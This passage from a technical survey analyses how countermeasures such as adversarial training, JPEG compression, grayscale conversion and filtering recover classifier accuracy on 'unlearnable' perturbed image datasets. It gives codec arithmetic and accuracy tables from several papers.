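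Recent work has mostly tested adversarial training on new perturbations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, make images of different classes more alike to raise the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the perturbed data. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 28.12% accuracy after ordinary training and 74.5% after adversarial training with PGD. They compare the 74.5% with the about 95% that ordinary training reaches on clean data, and call the adversarially trained model largely unusable.

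That comparison attributes to the perturbation the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Both Tao and colleagues and Liu, Zhao and Larson reached only about 85% accuracy with adversarial training on clean data. If the same holds in this setup, the perturbation accounts for roughly half of the gap, or 10 points, which would still make it more resistant than EM or TAP.

According to *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), Tao and colleagues were the first to use adversarial training against unlearnable data. REM works against adversarial training when the trainer's radius is relatively small, so the paper's claim that REM later defeated it is too strong for a trainer who can choose the radius. Liu, Zhao and Larson recovered 82.99% accuracy on REM, and Zhu, Yu and Gao recovered 81.06%.

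Zhu, Miao and colleagues report that their newer perturbation, which lowers the mutual information between clean and perturbed features, does more damage than earlier ones even under adversarial training. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports low accuracy, often close to random guessing, under every countermeasure it covers, including adversarial training. These results are compatible with Theorem 1. If a perturbation stays within its budget and clean accuracy is still near chance after adversarial training, then the trainer's radius was smaller than the budget, training never reached a low adversarial risk, or what the network learned did not generalize to new images.

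## How JPEG compression removes a bounded perturbation

Unlike adversarial training, JPEG compression changes the data before training starts. The trainer compresses and decompresses every training image once, then trains as usual. JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less precisely, which often removes a faint perturbation too.

Liu, Zhao and Larson compressed only the training images, using JPEG at a low quality factor of 10. ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 21.05% to 81.50% on EM data and from 8.17% to 83.87% on TAP data. Compressing the test images as well lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points on all twelve perturbations.

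Starting in 2016, researchers used JPEG compression to defend against adversarial examples, assuming that such attacks are high-frequency noise. Attackers who knew about the compression could adapt to it.

### The codec, step by step

The numbers below are for libjpeg, a widely used open-source JPEG library, with its default settings. Compression and decompression go as follows:

1. The encoder converts red, green and blue (R, G, B) into a brightness channel Y and two colour channels, Cb and Cr:

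$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

$$C_b=128-0.169R-0.331G+0.5B$$

$$C_r=128+0.5R-0.419G-0.081B$$

2. It averages each 2-by-2 square of values in the colour channels, which keeps a quarter of the colour data. A CIFAR-10 image becomes one 32-by-32 brightness channel and two 16-by-16 colour channels.
3. It cuts each channel into 8-by-8 blocks, subtracts 128 from every value, and applies a cosine transform to each block. The transform rewrites the block's 64 values f(x, y) as 64 coefficients, each of which measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains:

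$$C_{uv}=\tfrac14 a_u a_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here a₀ = 1/√2 and the other a's are 1. C₀₀ is eight times the block's average, and C₇₇ measures the finest checkerboard-like detail.

4. It divides each coefficient by a quantisation step q_uv and rounds to the nearest whole number, k_uv = round(C_uv / q_uv).
5. It stores these whole numbers without further loss.
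6. The decoder multiplies each k_uv by q_uv, reverses the cosine transform, enlarges the colour channels to full size, and converts back to red, green and blue.

Everything before step 4 is linear, apart from small effects of rounding pixel values, so the coefficients of a perturbed image are the coefficients of the clean image plus those of the perturbation. Almost all the information loss happens in step 4, with some in the colour averaging of step 2.

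### How the quality factor sets the steps

JPEG software starts from two standard tables of 64 base values T_uv, one for brightness and one for colour. The quality factor Q, from 1 to 100, scales both tables:

$$S=\begin{cases}\lfloor 5000/Q\rfloor & Q<50\\ 200-2Q & Q\ge 50\end{cases}\qquad q_{uv}=\min\!\Big(255,\ \max\!\Big(1,\ \Big\lfloor\frac{S\,T_{uv}+50}{100}\Big\rfloor\Big)\Big)$$

At quality 50, the steps equal the base values. The brightness table has 16 at the lowest frequency and 99 at the highest, and the colour table has 17 and 99. At quality 10, S is 500, so the lowest brightness frequency gets a step of 80. The highest would get 495, but the formula caps it at 255.

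| Quality | S | Brightness, lowest frequency | Brightness, highest frequency | Colour, lowest frequency | Colour, highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 80 | 255 | 85 | 255 |
| 30 | 166 | 27 | 164 | 28 | 164 |
| 50 | 100 | 16 | 99 | 17 | 99 |
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 59 | 10 | 59 |
| 90 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 20 |

The base values do not always rise with frequency. At quality 10, the smallest brightness step is 50, at a frequency slightly above the lowest.

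### How far the perturbation can move a coefficient

The brightness weights add up to 1, so the usual budget of 8 levels per colour value also limits the change in brightness to 8 levels. The same limit holds in each colour channel, where the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, and averaging 2-by-2 squares cannot raise it.

Now take one 8-by-8 block and write the perturbation's 64 values as a vector d. Each coefficient is the inner product of d with a wave pattern b_uv of length 1, because the transform is orthonormal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

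$$|b_{uv}\cdot d|\ \le\ \|b_{uv}\|_2\,\|d\|_2\ \le\ 1\cdot\sqrt{64\cdot 8^2}\ =\ 64.$$

A uniform shift of 8 levels reaches this limit. The lowest-frequency pattern has the value 1/8 everywhere, so its coefficient changes by 64 × 8 × 1/8 = 64. The values in the highest-frequency pattern vary in size, so its coefficient can change by at most about 52.5.

The transform also preserves the length of d, so the squares of the 64 coefficient changes add up to at most 64². A perturbation that reaches this limit in one coefficient therefore leaves the others unchanged, and if the change is spread evenly, each coefficient changes by at most 8.

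Many high-frequency coefficients in photographs are close to zero, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose one is exactly zero in the clean image. Even if the perturbation changes it by 64, JPEG at quality 10 divides that by a quantization step of 255 and rounds the result, 0.25, to 0, so the decoder restores none of the change. The same happens at every frequency whose step exceeds 128, which is true of 45 of the 64 brightness steps.

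At the lowest frequency, however, the perturbation can survive compression. If the coefficient starts at zero, a change of 64 gives 64/80 = 0.8, which rounds to 1. The decoder then restores a coefficient of 80, a uniform shift of 10 levels, which is slightly larger than the original perturbation.

At quality 90, the step is 20 for the high-frequency change and 3 for the uniform shift. The largest high-frequency change, 52.5, rounds to three steps and comes back as 60, while a uniform shift of 64 comes back as 63. A perturbation spread evenly, with a change of 8 in every coefficient, also partly survives. If the coefficients start at zero, the change is kept in 43 of the 64 brightness coefficients at quality 90 and in none at quality 10.

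JPEG compresses colour more heavily than brightness. At quality 10, a change of 64 to a zero coefficient disappears at 58 of the 64 colour frequencies. At quality 90, a change of 8 disappears at 51 of them. A colour pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel cancels in the 2-by-2 averaging at any quality. A uniform colour shift is much harder to remove. At quality 10, a shift of 8 levels gives 64/85 = 0.75, which rounds to 1, so the decoder produces a shift of nearly 11 levels. This is why some perturbations need to be removed by converting the images to grayscale.

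The same calculation helps explain why JPEG works on the one-pixel shortcut (OPS), where adversarial training failed. Turning one black pixel white changes its brightness by 255, but each wave pattern has a value of at most about 0.24 at any pixel. No coefficient therefore changes by more than about 61, and the typical change is 32. These changes are small enough that JPEG at quality 10 removes most of them. Clean accuracy on OPS reached 82.53% with JPEG.

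### What remains after rounding

In coefficients that are not near zero, rounding can preserve the perturbation on average. Suppose the perturbation adds d to a coefficient, where d is smaller than the step q. The rounded value either stays the same or rises by q, depending on where the clean coefficient lay between two multiples of q. If those positions are spread evenly across the images, the rounded value rises in a fraction d/q of them, so the average change is q × d/q = d, the same amount the protector added.

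Rounding therefore preserves the perturbation's average at these frequencies, but it replaces the same small change in every image with a large change in some images and none in others. For a change d and a rounding step q, the resulting standard deviation is √(d(q − d)). At the lowest brightness frequency and quality 10, a change of 8 becomes a jump of 80 in 10% of images. The average is still 8, but the standard deviation is 24. A full uniform shift of 64 survives better because 80% of images jump, giving a standard deviation of 32 against an average of 64.

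The perturbation that remains after compression depends on the image and is less consistent within a class. Zhu, Miao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to help the trainer. Assuming that the features within each class are roughly Gaussian, they prove an upper bound on the mutual information between clean and perturbed features. The bound falls as the perturbed features within a class become more alike, and their perturbation is designed to make them alike. JPEG makes them less alike, which raises the bound, but a higher upper bound does not prove that the mutual information itself rises.

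Liu, Zhao and Larson tested rounding pixel values directly, without the cosine transform, by reducing every colour channel to two bits, or four possible values. Accuracy reached only 36.46% on EM and 45.99% on TAP, compared with 88.65% on clean data treated the same way. JPEG at quality 30 gave 70.48% on EM, 84.82% on TAP and 89.49% on clean data. Pixel values, unlike high-frequency coefficients, do not cluster near zero, so rounding them mostly distorts the perturbation rather than removing it.

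Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, measured what remains of a perturbation after compression in a different setting, textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new object from a few photographs by fitting the vector for one new word. The photographs were 512 by 512 pixels, and the perturbation budget was 16 levels, twice the usual one. Before compression, a histogram of the perturbation's values had two peaks, one towards the positive limit and one towards the negative. After JPEG at quality 25, the remaining difference from the clean images had a single bell-shaped peak around zero. The pattern held for all six perturbation methods they examined.

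They conclude that random compression errors have replaced the optimised signal. The histograms are consistent with that but cannot prove it, because a histogram ignores the position of pixels and would look much the same if traces of the original pattern remained. Compressing a clean photograph also produces errors on both sides of zero.

Their results suggest that some of the signal remains after JPEG compression. They scored how closely the generated pictures resembled the real object. Without any countermeasure, the average score over the six perturbations was 0.21. JPEG alone raised it to 0.37, still short of the 0.46 from clean photographs. The task has no classes, so the experiment does not test whether the leftover error still predicts a label.

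JPEG compression also lacks the guarantee that Theorem 1 gives adversarial training. The compressed image can be further from the clean image than the perturbed one was, because rounding at quality 10 can change a single coefficient by more than the protector could. Compression works when it makes the label hard to infer from the perturbation, even if it doesn't restore the original pixels.

### Accuracy at different quality factors

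Two groups trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 compressed at a range of quality factors, with no other countermeasure. Each cell below gives two clean accuracies in percent, the first from Liu, Zhao and Larson and the second from Liu, Chen and Zhang.

| Training data | Quality 10 | Quality 30 | Quality 50 | Quality 70 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.38 / 83.90 | 89.49 / 87.67 | 90.80 / 87.87 | 91.85 / 89.74 | 93.06 / 90.99 |
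| EM | 81.50 / 80.94 | 70.48 / 70.94 | 54.22 / 55.12 | 42.23 / 44.15 | 21.98 / 25.75 |
| REM | 82.28 / 82.79 | 77.73 / 83.56 | 71.19 / 82.85 | 63.39 / 81.64 | 37.89 / 67.21 |
| TAP | 83.87 / 83.14 | 84.82 / 84.01 | 77.98 / 78.69 | 57.45 / 64.80 | 11.97 / 20.10 |
| SEP | 84.37 / 82.43 | 87.57 / 87.08 | 82.25 / 83.08 | 59.09 / 64.09 | 8.06 / 12.18 |
| NTGA | 69.49 / 74.64 | 66.83 / 67.31 | 64.28 / 63.48 | 60.19 / 53.70 | 53.24 / 41.57 |
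| AR | 85.15 / 83.35 | 89.17 / 87.64 | 86.11 / 86.53 | 80.01 / 79.61 | 54.41 / 53.53 |
| LSP | 78.69 / 79.34 | 42.11 / 40.20 | 33.99 / 34.72 | 29.19 / 29.94 | 26.66 / 26.17 |

At quality 50, the two sets of results are within one percentage point of each other for every perturbation except REM, where they differ by almost 12 points. The REM gap grows to 29 points at quality 90. The groups used different learning rates and numbers of training epochs, but it is not obvious why this would affect only REM.

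Light compression removes little of the perturbation, as expected from the arithmetic. At quality 90, EM and TAP data are almost as damaging as without compression. TAP, SEP and AR all did better at quality 30 than at quality 10 in both groups' experiments, so Liu, Zhao and Larson's statement that milder settings give worse results is true only on average. At quality 30, JPEG has already removed most of these three perturbations, and coarser rounding mainly removes useful detail. Accuracy on AR at quality 30 was within 0.4 points of accuracy on compressed clean data in both experiments. EM and LSP needed the coarsest setting.

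LSP has the sharpest drop, from about 79% at quality 10 to about 41% at quality 30, probably because its 8-by-8 patches are the same size as JPEG blocks. If the trainer compresses the images before cropping them, the patches and blocks line up, and the whole perturbation goes into the lowest-frequency coefficients.

LSP's ℓ2 budget of 1 allows a change of about 4.6 levels per colour value. JPEG mixes the three independently drawn colour channels into brightness, which leaves a change of about 3 levels, or roughly 25 in the lowest-frequency coefficient. At quality 10, JPEG rounds that coefficient in steps of 80, which scatters a change of 25 with a standard deviation of 37. At quality 20 the step is 40 and the standard deviation is 19. At quality 30 they fall to 27 and 7, so the perturbation survives almost intact. Liu, Chen and Zhang measured 54.04% accuracy at quality 20, between the results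 at qualities 10 and 30.

The PIL paper suggests that PIL and LSP perturbations resist JPEG because both rest on linear separability, which it considers a more fundamental basis for unlearnable data. PIL, which is generated with a linear surrogate, does resist compression fairly well. Models trained on PIL data reached 76.71% accuracy after compression at quality 10, 58.37% at quality 30 and 35.26% at quality 90. But EM, REM and TAP perturbations are also perfectly linearly separable, and REM is among the easiest to remove in the paper's results. At quality 10, NTGA was more resistant than PIL or LSP, with an accuracy of 74.64%. Whether a pattern stays separable after rounding depends on which coefficients it occupies and how much it changes them.

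### Larger budgets and larger images

Doubling the protector's budget to 16/255 doubles the limit on the change to each coefficient to 128. At quality 10, the largest possible change at the highest frequency is about 105, so a near-zero coefficient there still rounds to zero. A uniform shift of 16 levels changes the DC coefficient by 128, which exceeds its step of 80, so the rounded value always moves by at least one step. Smooth perturbations should therefore gain more from the larger budget than finely detailed ones.

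Liu, Zhao and Larson found roughly this pattern. With the doubled budget, accuracy after JPEG stayed about the same on TAP (84.19%) and SEP (84.35%) but fell to 76.59% on REM and 63.44% on EM. The EM figure is doubtful because an appendix to the same paper gives 84.32% for EM at that budget.

JPEG also worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Compression at quality 10 gave 57.79% on clean data, 56.01% on EM, 58.18% on SEP and 53.49% on LSP. The recovery was much weaker on full-size photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

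| Training data (ImageNet subset) | No countermeasure | JPEG at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.04 | 58.20 |
| EM | 31.52 | 49.88 |
| TAP | 24.64 | 44.74 |
| LSP | 26.32 | 30.78 |
| REM | 11.12 | 18.16 |

Image size may explain part of this. An 8-by-8 block covers one-sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image but only a tiny part of a full-size photograph. A pattern that varies smoothly across the photograph is nearly uniform within each block, and JPEG preserves uniform shifts best. This would fit the results for LSP and REM, but it is less clear why TAP, which has finer patterns, also kept much of its effect. The near-complete recovery on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor predictor of how well JPEG works on full-size photographs.

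### JPEG combined with a low-pass filter

*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports another quality sweep on CIFAR-10, but it combines JPEG with a low-pass filter, which removes the highest frequencies from the whole image. The results therefore do not measure JPEG alone, though the paper also reports results for the filter without JPEG, which helps to separate the two effects. The table includes three perturbations not discussed so far: transferable unlearnable examples (TUE), game unlearnable examples (GUE) and provably unlearnable examples (PUE).

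| Training data | Filter alone | Filter and quality 90 | Filter and quality 50 | Filter and quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.41 | 87.90 | 86.09 | 82.24 |
| EM | 23.56 | 25.48 | 69.07 | 81.93 |
| LSP | 54.16 | 57.48 | 76.57 | 82.03 |
| GUE | 41.97 | 43.38 | 71.26 | 78.88 |
| TUE | 52.16 | 54.62 | 56.25 | 59.53 |
| PUE | 23.60 | 23.76 | 31.73 | 54.84 |

At quality 90, JPEG adds at most about 3 points to the filter's result, which is consistent with the other sweeps. At quality 10, EM and LSP come within half a point of clean data given the same treatment.

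The LSP results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. At quality 30, Cai and colleagues report 81.59%, about twice what either of the other groups obtained without the filter. A filter that removes fine detail should have little effect on patches 8 pixels wide. Cai and colleagues set every perturbation's budget to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so their version of LSP may differ from the other groups'.

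Coarse JPEG compression does not defeat every established perturbation, even when combined with a filter. At quality 10, accuracy on TUE and PUE was still 23 and 27 points below accuracy on clean data processed the same way. In neither case did the protector include JPEG compression when optimising the perturbation.

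## Why some perturbations need JPEG and others need colour removal

Converting the training images to grayscale can work better than JPEG, but only on some perturbations. On EM data, grayscale raises ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 93.01%, compared with 81.50% for JPEG at quality 10. On TAP data, grayscale leaves accuracy at 9.11%, while JPEG raises it to 83.87%. Liu, Zhao and Larson, who reported these figures, attribute the difference to how long the protector trained the surrogate model.

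### How the surrogate's training shapes the perturbation

Five of the twelve perturbations (EM, REM, NTGA, Deep Confuse and ShortcutGen) are generated using surrogate models with little or no training. They vary slowly across the image but differ strongly between the red, green and blue channels, so they look like soft patches of colour. TAP, SEP, Hypocritical and TensorClog use fully trained surrogates and have fine-grained patterns. The other three use no surrogate. LSP consists of smooth patches, AR is a fine texture, and OPS changes a single pixel, which is an extreme case of fine detail.

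The proposed cause is the frequency principle, an observation that deep networks fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. The protector computes a perturbation from the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, so the perturbation takes on the patterns the surrogate responds to at that stage of its training. Early in training these are mostly broad patterns, and by the end they also include fine detail.

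EM and TAP differ in both their objectives and their surrogates, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Liu, Zhao and Larson therefore computed perturbations against a surrogate at training epochs 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60. They tried both minimising and maximising the loss, under both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 budget. The patterns became finer at later epochs with either loss, which suggests that training stage is the cause.

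However, they judged this from pictures without measuring frequencies, and they report no accuracies for networks trained on these intermediate perturbations. The check links training stage to appearance but does not show that the best countermeasure changes too. The frequency principle is also about how fast a network's output changes as its whole input changes, which is slightly different from the frequency of patterns within an image. A function can vary slowly in that sense and still respond to a fine pattern in the image. The principle also does not explain why early surrogates produce such large colour differences.

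In another experiment, a network was trained on the EM and TAP perturbations added together. It quickly reached high accuracy on images with the EM perturbation but not on images with the TAP perturbation. This fits the idea that networks learn smooth patterns first, though EM may also be easier to learn for other reasons.

### What grayscale conversion removes

Grayscale conversion sets all three colour channels of each pixel to the weighted sum that JPEG uses for brightness. Suppose a perturbation raises red and blue by 8 levels and lowers green by 8. The grayscale value changes by 8 × (0.299 − 0.587 + 0.114), or about −1.4 levels, so most of the perturbation cancels. If red and green rise by 8 and blue falls by 8, the grayscale value rises by about 6.2 levels. If all three channels rise by 8, it rises by the full 8 levels.

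Cancellation cannot fully explain the recovery. Liu, Zhao and Larson also copied a single channel into the other two, which keeps that channel's perturbation at full strength, yet accuracy on EM data still reached 86.60% with red, 86.73% with green and 87.91% with blue. Averaging the channels gave 91.83%, so most of the recovery comes from removing the differences between channels. A likely reason is that the three channels of a photograph usually rise and fall together, so an artificial difference between them stands out. A brightness change of the same size is harder to detect because the photograph's own brightness varies much more.

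Shuffling the channels also tests this, since it keeps the whole perturbation but stops the network from relying on which channel is which. Liu, Chen and Zhang tried both operations on CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Shuffled channels | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45 | 91.99 | 88.84 |
| EM | 24.82 | 57.64 | 89.15 |
| LSP | 23.92 | 73.04 | 82.79 |
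| REM | 23.24 | 64.37 | 69.35 |
| NTGA | 30.22 | 56.21 | 70.55 |
| AR | 17.57 | 14.25 | 38.38 |
| TAP | 19.11 | 13.56 | 19.38 |
| SEP | 8.94 | 9.80 | 9.61 |
| PIL | 12.87 | 10.88 | 17.01 |

Shuffling helps by at least 26 points on the four smooth perturbations and does not noticeably help on any of the others. PIL, whose surrogate is a linear classifier, behaves like the fine-grained group under shuffling. The explanation based on training stages does not clearly predict what should happen with a linear surrogate.

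Grayscale probably leaves some of the EM perturbation in the images. When Liu, Zhao and Larson perturbed only the automobile class, accuracy on that class was 0.1% without a countermeasure, 48.6% with grayscale and 94.3% with JPEG. A faint trace may be enough for the network to rely on when only one class has it.

Averaging the EM and TAP perturbations gave an accuracy of 36.07% with no countermeasure, 18.93% with grayscale and 84.62% with JPEG. Grayscale lowered accuracy, probably because it removed the EM pattern and left the network to learn the TAP pattern.

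### Comparing the countermeasures

The next table shows clean accuracy in percent from the 2023 comparison. "Two bits" means rounding the pixel values directly, and the median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Where two tables in the paper differ by more than four points, the cell shows both figures.

| Training data | Surrogate | Grayscale | JPEG, quality 10 | Grayscale and JPEG | Two bits | Median filter |
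|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 92.41 | 85.38 | 83.79 | 88.65 | 85.94 |
| EM | early | 93.01 | 81.50 | 83.06 | 36.46 | 21.70 |
| REM | early | 92.84 | 82.28 | 83.00 | 40.77 | 31.57 |
| Deep Confuse | early | 93.07 | 81.84 | 83.09 | 61.10 | 15.82 |
| ShortcutGen | untrained | 86.42 | 79.49 | 79.21 | 70.14 | 49.53 |
| NTGA | early | 74.32 | 69.49 | 69.86 | 62.50 | 42.91 |
| TAP | fully trained | 9.11 | 83.87 | 81.94 | 45.99 | 32.75 |
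| SEP | fully trained | 3.57 | 84.37 | 82.18 | 47.43 | 35.65 |
| Hypocritical | fully trained | 61.86 | 85.45 | 82.94 | 83.50 | 65.53 |
| TensorClog | fully trained | 79.75 | 85.29 | 82.43 | 84.85 | 84.27 |
| LSP | none | 82.47 or 75.77 | 83.01 or 78.69 | 79.05 | 66.19 or 48.27 | 29.85 |
| AR | none | 34.04 or 69.37 | 85.15 | 82.81 | 31.54 | 70.96 |
| OPS | none | 42.44 | 82.53 | 79.10 | 53.76 | 85.16 |

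Several grayscale figures are unreliable. AR has two values, 34.04% and 69.37%, for what appears to be the same experiment. Liu, Chen and Zhang report 38.38%, which supports the lower value. For LSP they report 82.79%, which supports the higher of the two LSP values.

The 92.84% grayscale accuracy for REM is probably too high. When Liu, Zhao and Larson also converted the test images to grayscale, accuracy was 73.38%, although this changed the clean result by only 0.2 points. Four other convolutional networks reached between 66% and 78% on REM with grayscale, and Liu, Chen and Zhang got 69.35% with ResNet-18. If the true accuracy is near 70%, JPEG works better than grayscale on REM, contrary to what one would expect from its early surrogate. On the ImageNet subset, grayscale works better, with 44.70% compared to 18.16% for JPEG.

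JPEG at quality 10 works on both kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10, so few of them strictly need colour removal. But grayscale does less damage to the photograph. It lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data by about 2 points, compared with 9 for JPEG. On CIFAR-100, grayscale lowers clean-data accuracy by less than 6 points and JPEG by almost 20, and on EM data grayscale reaches 67.46% accuracy, about 11 points more than JPEG.

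A trainer who does not know the perturbation can apply both JPEG and grayscale. For every perturbation except NTGA, this gives accuracy within five points of what the same combination reaches on clean data. But adding grayscale to JPEG gains at most 1.6 points, and it loses about 2 to 3.5 points on TAP, SEP, AR and OPS. Grayscale adds little because coarse JPEG already removes most colour detail.

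Reducing the number of bits works less well. Rounding preserves a small shift on average, so a network can still detect it in a smooth patch by combining many pixels. Liu, Zhao and Larson group this method with JPEG as a remedy for fine-grained perturbations, but their results barely support this. In the bit-reduction column, accuracy is lowest on AR and exceeds 60% on two smooth perturbations, Deep Confuse and ShortcutGen. With three bits, accuracy falls to 18.29% on TAP and 10.01% on SEP.

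### Smoothing filters

If JPEG worked simply by removing fine detail, blurring the training images should work too. The 2023 comparison included three smoothing filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, but the Gaussian filter could not test this because it leaves an 8-bit image unchanged. Its standard deviation was 0.1 pixels, so a neighbouring pixel's weight relative to the centre is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

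The Gaussian results are therefore effectively a second run with no countermeasure, and they roughly show how much the figures vary by chance. Most changed by about two points or less, but EM fell from 21.05% to 12.41% and OPS from 36.55% to 19.29%. Small differences between weak countermeasures in these tables therefore deserve little weight.

The mean filter lowered accuracy on clean data to 45.32%, probably because the networks trained on blurred images and were then tested on sharp ones. AR reached 45.15%, almost the same as clean data, so blurring removes nearly all of AR's effect. TAP reached 21.82% and EM 20.60%.

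The median filter works well against OPS because a single unusual pixel is rarely the median of its neighbourhood. Accuracy on filtered OPS data was 85.16%, within one percentage point of the accuracy on clean data filtered the same way. With median filtering, TAP and SEP stayed below 36%, although JPEG restores both almost completely. Mild smoothing therefore cannot replace JPEG even on fine-grained perturbations, though a stronger filter might do better.

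### Is JPEG just a low-pass filter?

Cai and colleagues used such a filter in their FUSE paper. It removes every frequency above half the highest one along each axis, which leaves about a fifth of the image's frequency components. Accuracy rose from 13.54% to 54.16% on LSP, but only from 16.42% to 23.56% on EM.

JPEG at quality 10 brings EM to between 80% and 82%, with or without the filter. Since the filter had already removed the high frequencies, the additional 58 points must come from JPEG's effect on the remaining frequencies.

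Coarse rounding is the more likely cause of the result. JPEG also averages neighbouring colour values, but this is unlikely to explain it, because averaging leaves a smooth colour pattern almost unchanged. Standard JPEG software also averages colours the same way at every quality setting by default. If the experiments used that default, the quality 90 results show the effect of averaging with very little rounding, and at that quality JPEG barely helps on EM, with or without the filter.

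For TAP and SEP, JPEG may still work mainly as a low-pass filter. Models trained on these datasets already reach high accuracy at quality 30, where the rounding removes mostly fine detail, while accuracy for EM keeps improving down to quality 10. Cai and colleagues did not include TAP or SEP in their filtering experiments, so their comparison omits the perturbations most likely to be vulnerable to a sharp low-pass filter.

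Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) point out in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* that JPEG processes 8-by-8 blocks separately and rounds brightness and colour by different amounts. Its effect is therefore hard to attribute to a particular frequency range, because there is no single cutoff for the whole image. They instead apply a cosine transform to the entire image, keep the lowest frequencies exactly and discard the rest. On CUDA, the unbounded method that blurs each class differently, this filter alone raised accuracy from 23.25% to 37.48%, and adding random sharpening raised it to 78.53%. Blur is too different from an added pattern for these results to carry over to EM or TAP, but the same filter would be a useful test on both.

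An ablation could separate the steps of JPEG by training on EM, TAP and clean images processed in five ways:

1. Average the colour values without rounding any coefficients.
2. Round all coefficients at quality 10 but keep the colour channels at full resolution.
3. Round only the colour coefficients.
4. Round only the brightness coefficients.
5. Set to zero the coefficients that quality 10 usually rounds to zero, and keep the others exactly.

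If the 2023 account is right, rounding only colour should restore most of the accuracy on EM and little on TAP, and rounding only brightness should do the reverse. The fifth version tests the low-pass explanation directly. If it restores as much accuracy as full JPEG, discarding coefficients is enough, and rounding errors in the remaining coefficients contribute little.

### The dispute over high and low frequencies

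Cai and colleagues conclude from their filtering experiments that existing perturbations depend mainly on high frequencies. This conflicts with the 2023 account, in which EM, LSP and several others are smooth.

Their best evidence comes from CIFAR-100, where accuracy after low-pass filtering reached 58.64% on TUE and 56.23% on PUE, close to the 63.20% for filtered clean data. When they instead removed the low frequencies, EM still held accuracy between 10% and 15% at every cutoff, and LSP held it below 24%, so the high frequencies of both perturbations are harmful on their own. Oddly, clean data still gave 90.41% at the harshest cutoff, where very little of a photograph should remain. Low-pass filtering gave exactly the same figure, so the high-pass results would benefit from an independent repeat.

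A perturbation can be harmful at high frequencies without depending on them. EM kept accuracy near 24% after the low-pass filter and below 15% after the high-pass filter, which suggests either frequency range is enough to cause harm. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, low-pass filtering at the standard cutoff left accuracy between 18% and 23% for all five earlier perturbations, compared with 95.93% for clean data. For most of them, accuracy exceeded 60% only when the cutoff dropped to 0.2. So the components between 0.2 and 0.5, which are not high frequencies, were enough to cause most of the damage.

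LSP is harder for the 2023 account to explain. A pattern of random 8-by-8 patches has about 90% of its energy below the standard cutoff, yet filtering raised accuracy by 40 points. The network may rely on the sharp edges between patches, which contain little energy but are easy for a convolutional network to detect.

Some evidence also counts against a simple link between early surrogates and smooth patterns. Cai and colleagues' surrogate receives only ten training steps in each of 50 rounds, so it is still at an early stage. But when they trained their perturbation generator without randomly masking frequencies, it produced a pattern that relied heavily on high frequencies, and low-pass filtering restored accuracy to 57.35%.

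Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, measured the frequency content of perturbations directly. They divided each perturbation's power at a given frequency by the power of clean images at that frequency, and found that perturbations are relatively strong at middle and high frequencies. Because the power of photographs falls steeply as frequency rises, this ratio can be high at high frequencies even when the perturbation is strongest at low ones. For example, if a photograph's power falls as 1/f² and a perturbation's as 1/f, the ratio is eight times higher at frequency 8 than at frequency 1. The result appears to support Cai and colleagues, but it is also compatible with smooth perturbations, as long as they are less smooth than photographs.

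The groups also tested different versions of the perturbations. Cai and colleagues used a class-wise form of EM, in which all images of a class share a similar pattern, and a different budget for LSP. A fair comparison would require measuring separate brightness and colour spectra for each perturbation, including TAP, SEP and AR, then filtering the same files at several cutoffs.

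## Other ways to recover accuracy: augmentation, projection, generative purification and clean data

Adversarial training and coarse JPEG compression each reduce accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by more than nine points. Several later countermeasures are designed to recover accuracy with a smaller loss. The trainer can transform the images more aggressively during training, remove or rebuild part of each image beforehand, or slow learning in the layers that learn the shortcut. Adding clean images also helps and requires no special method.

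### Why Cutout, CutMix and Mixup do little

Most image classifiers train with data augmentation, which randomly alters copies of their images. Cutout blanks out a random square. CutMix pastes a rectangle from a second image into the first and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Mixup averages two whole images with weights λ and 1 − λ, and mixes their labels in the same way. Cai and colleagues tested all three with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

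| Training data | Ordinary training | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 95.10 | 95.50 | 95.01 |
| EM | 10.16 | 20.63 | 26.19 | 32.83 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 19.87 | 20.89 | 26.99 |
| AR | 11.75 | 12.36 | 18.02 | 14.59 |
| OPS | 15.56 | 61.68 | 76.40 | 33.13 |

EM, LSP and AR perturbations cover the whole image, so after Cutout removes a square, the rest still predicts the label. Mixup keeps the shortcut for a different reason. The mixture of two perturbed images is

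$$\lambda(x_1+\delta_1)+(1-\lambda)(x_2+\delta_2)=\big[\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2\big]+\big[\lambda\delta_1+(1-\lambda)\delta_2\big].$$

Suppose a linear detector outputs 1 for the perturbation of the first image's class and 0 for that of the second. On the mixed perturbation it outputs λ, which is the first class's share of the mixed label. In CutMix, the pasted rectangle includes its own perturbation, and the rectangle's share of the image area equals its class's share of the label.

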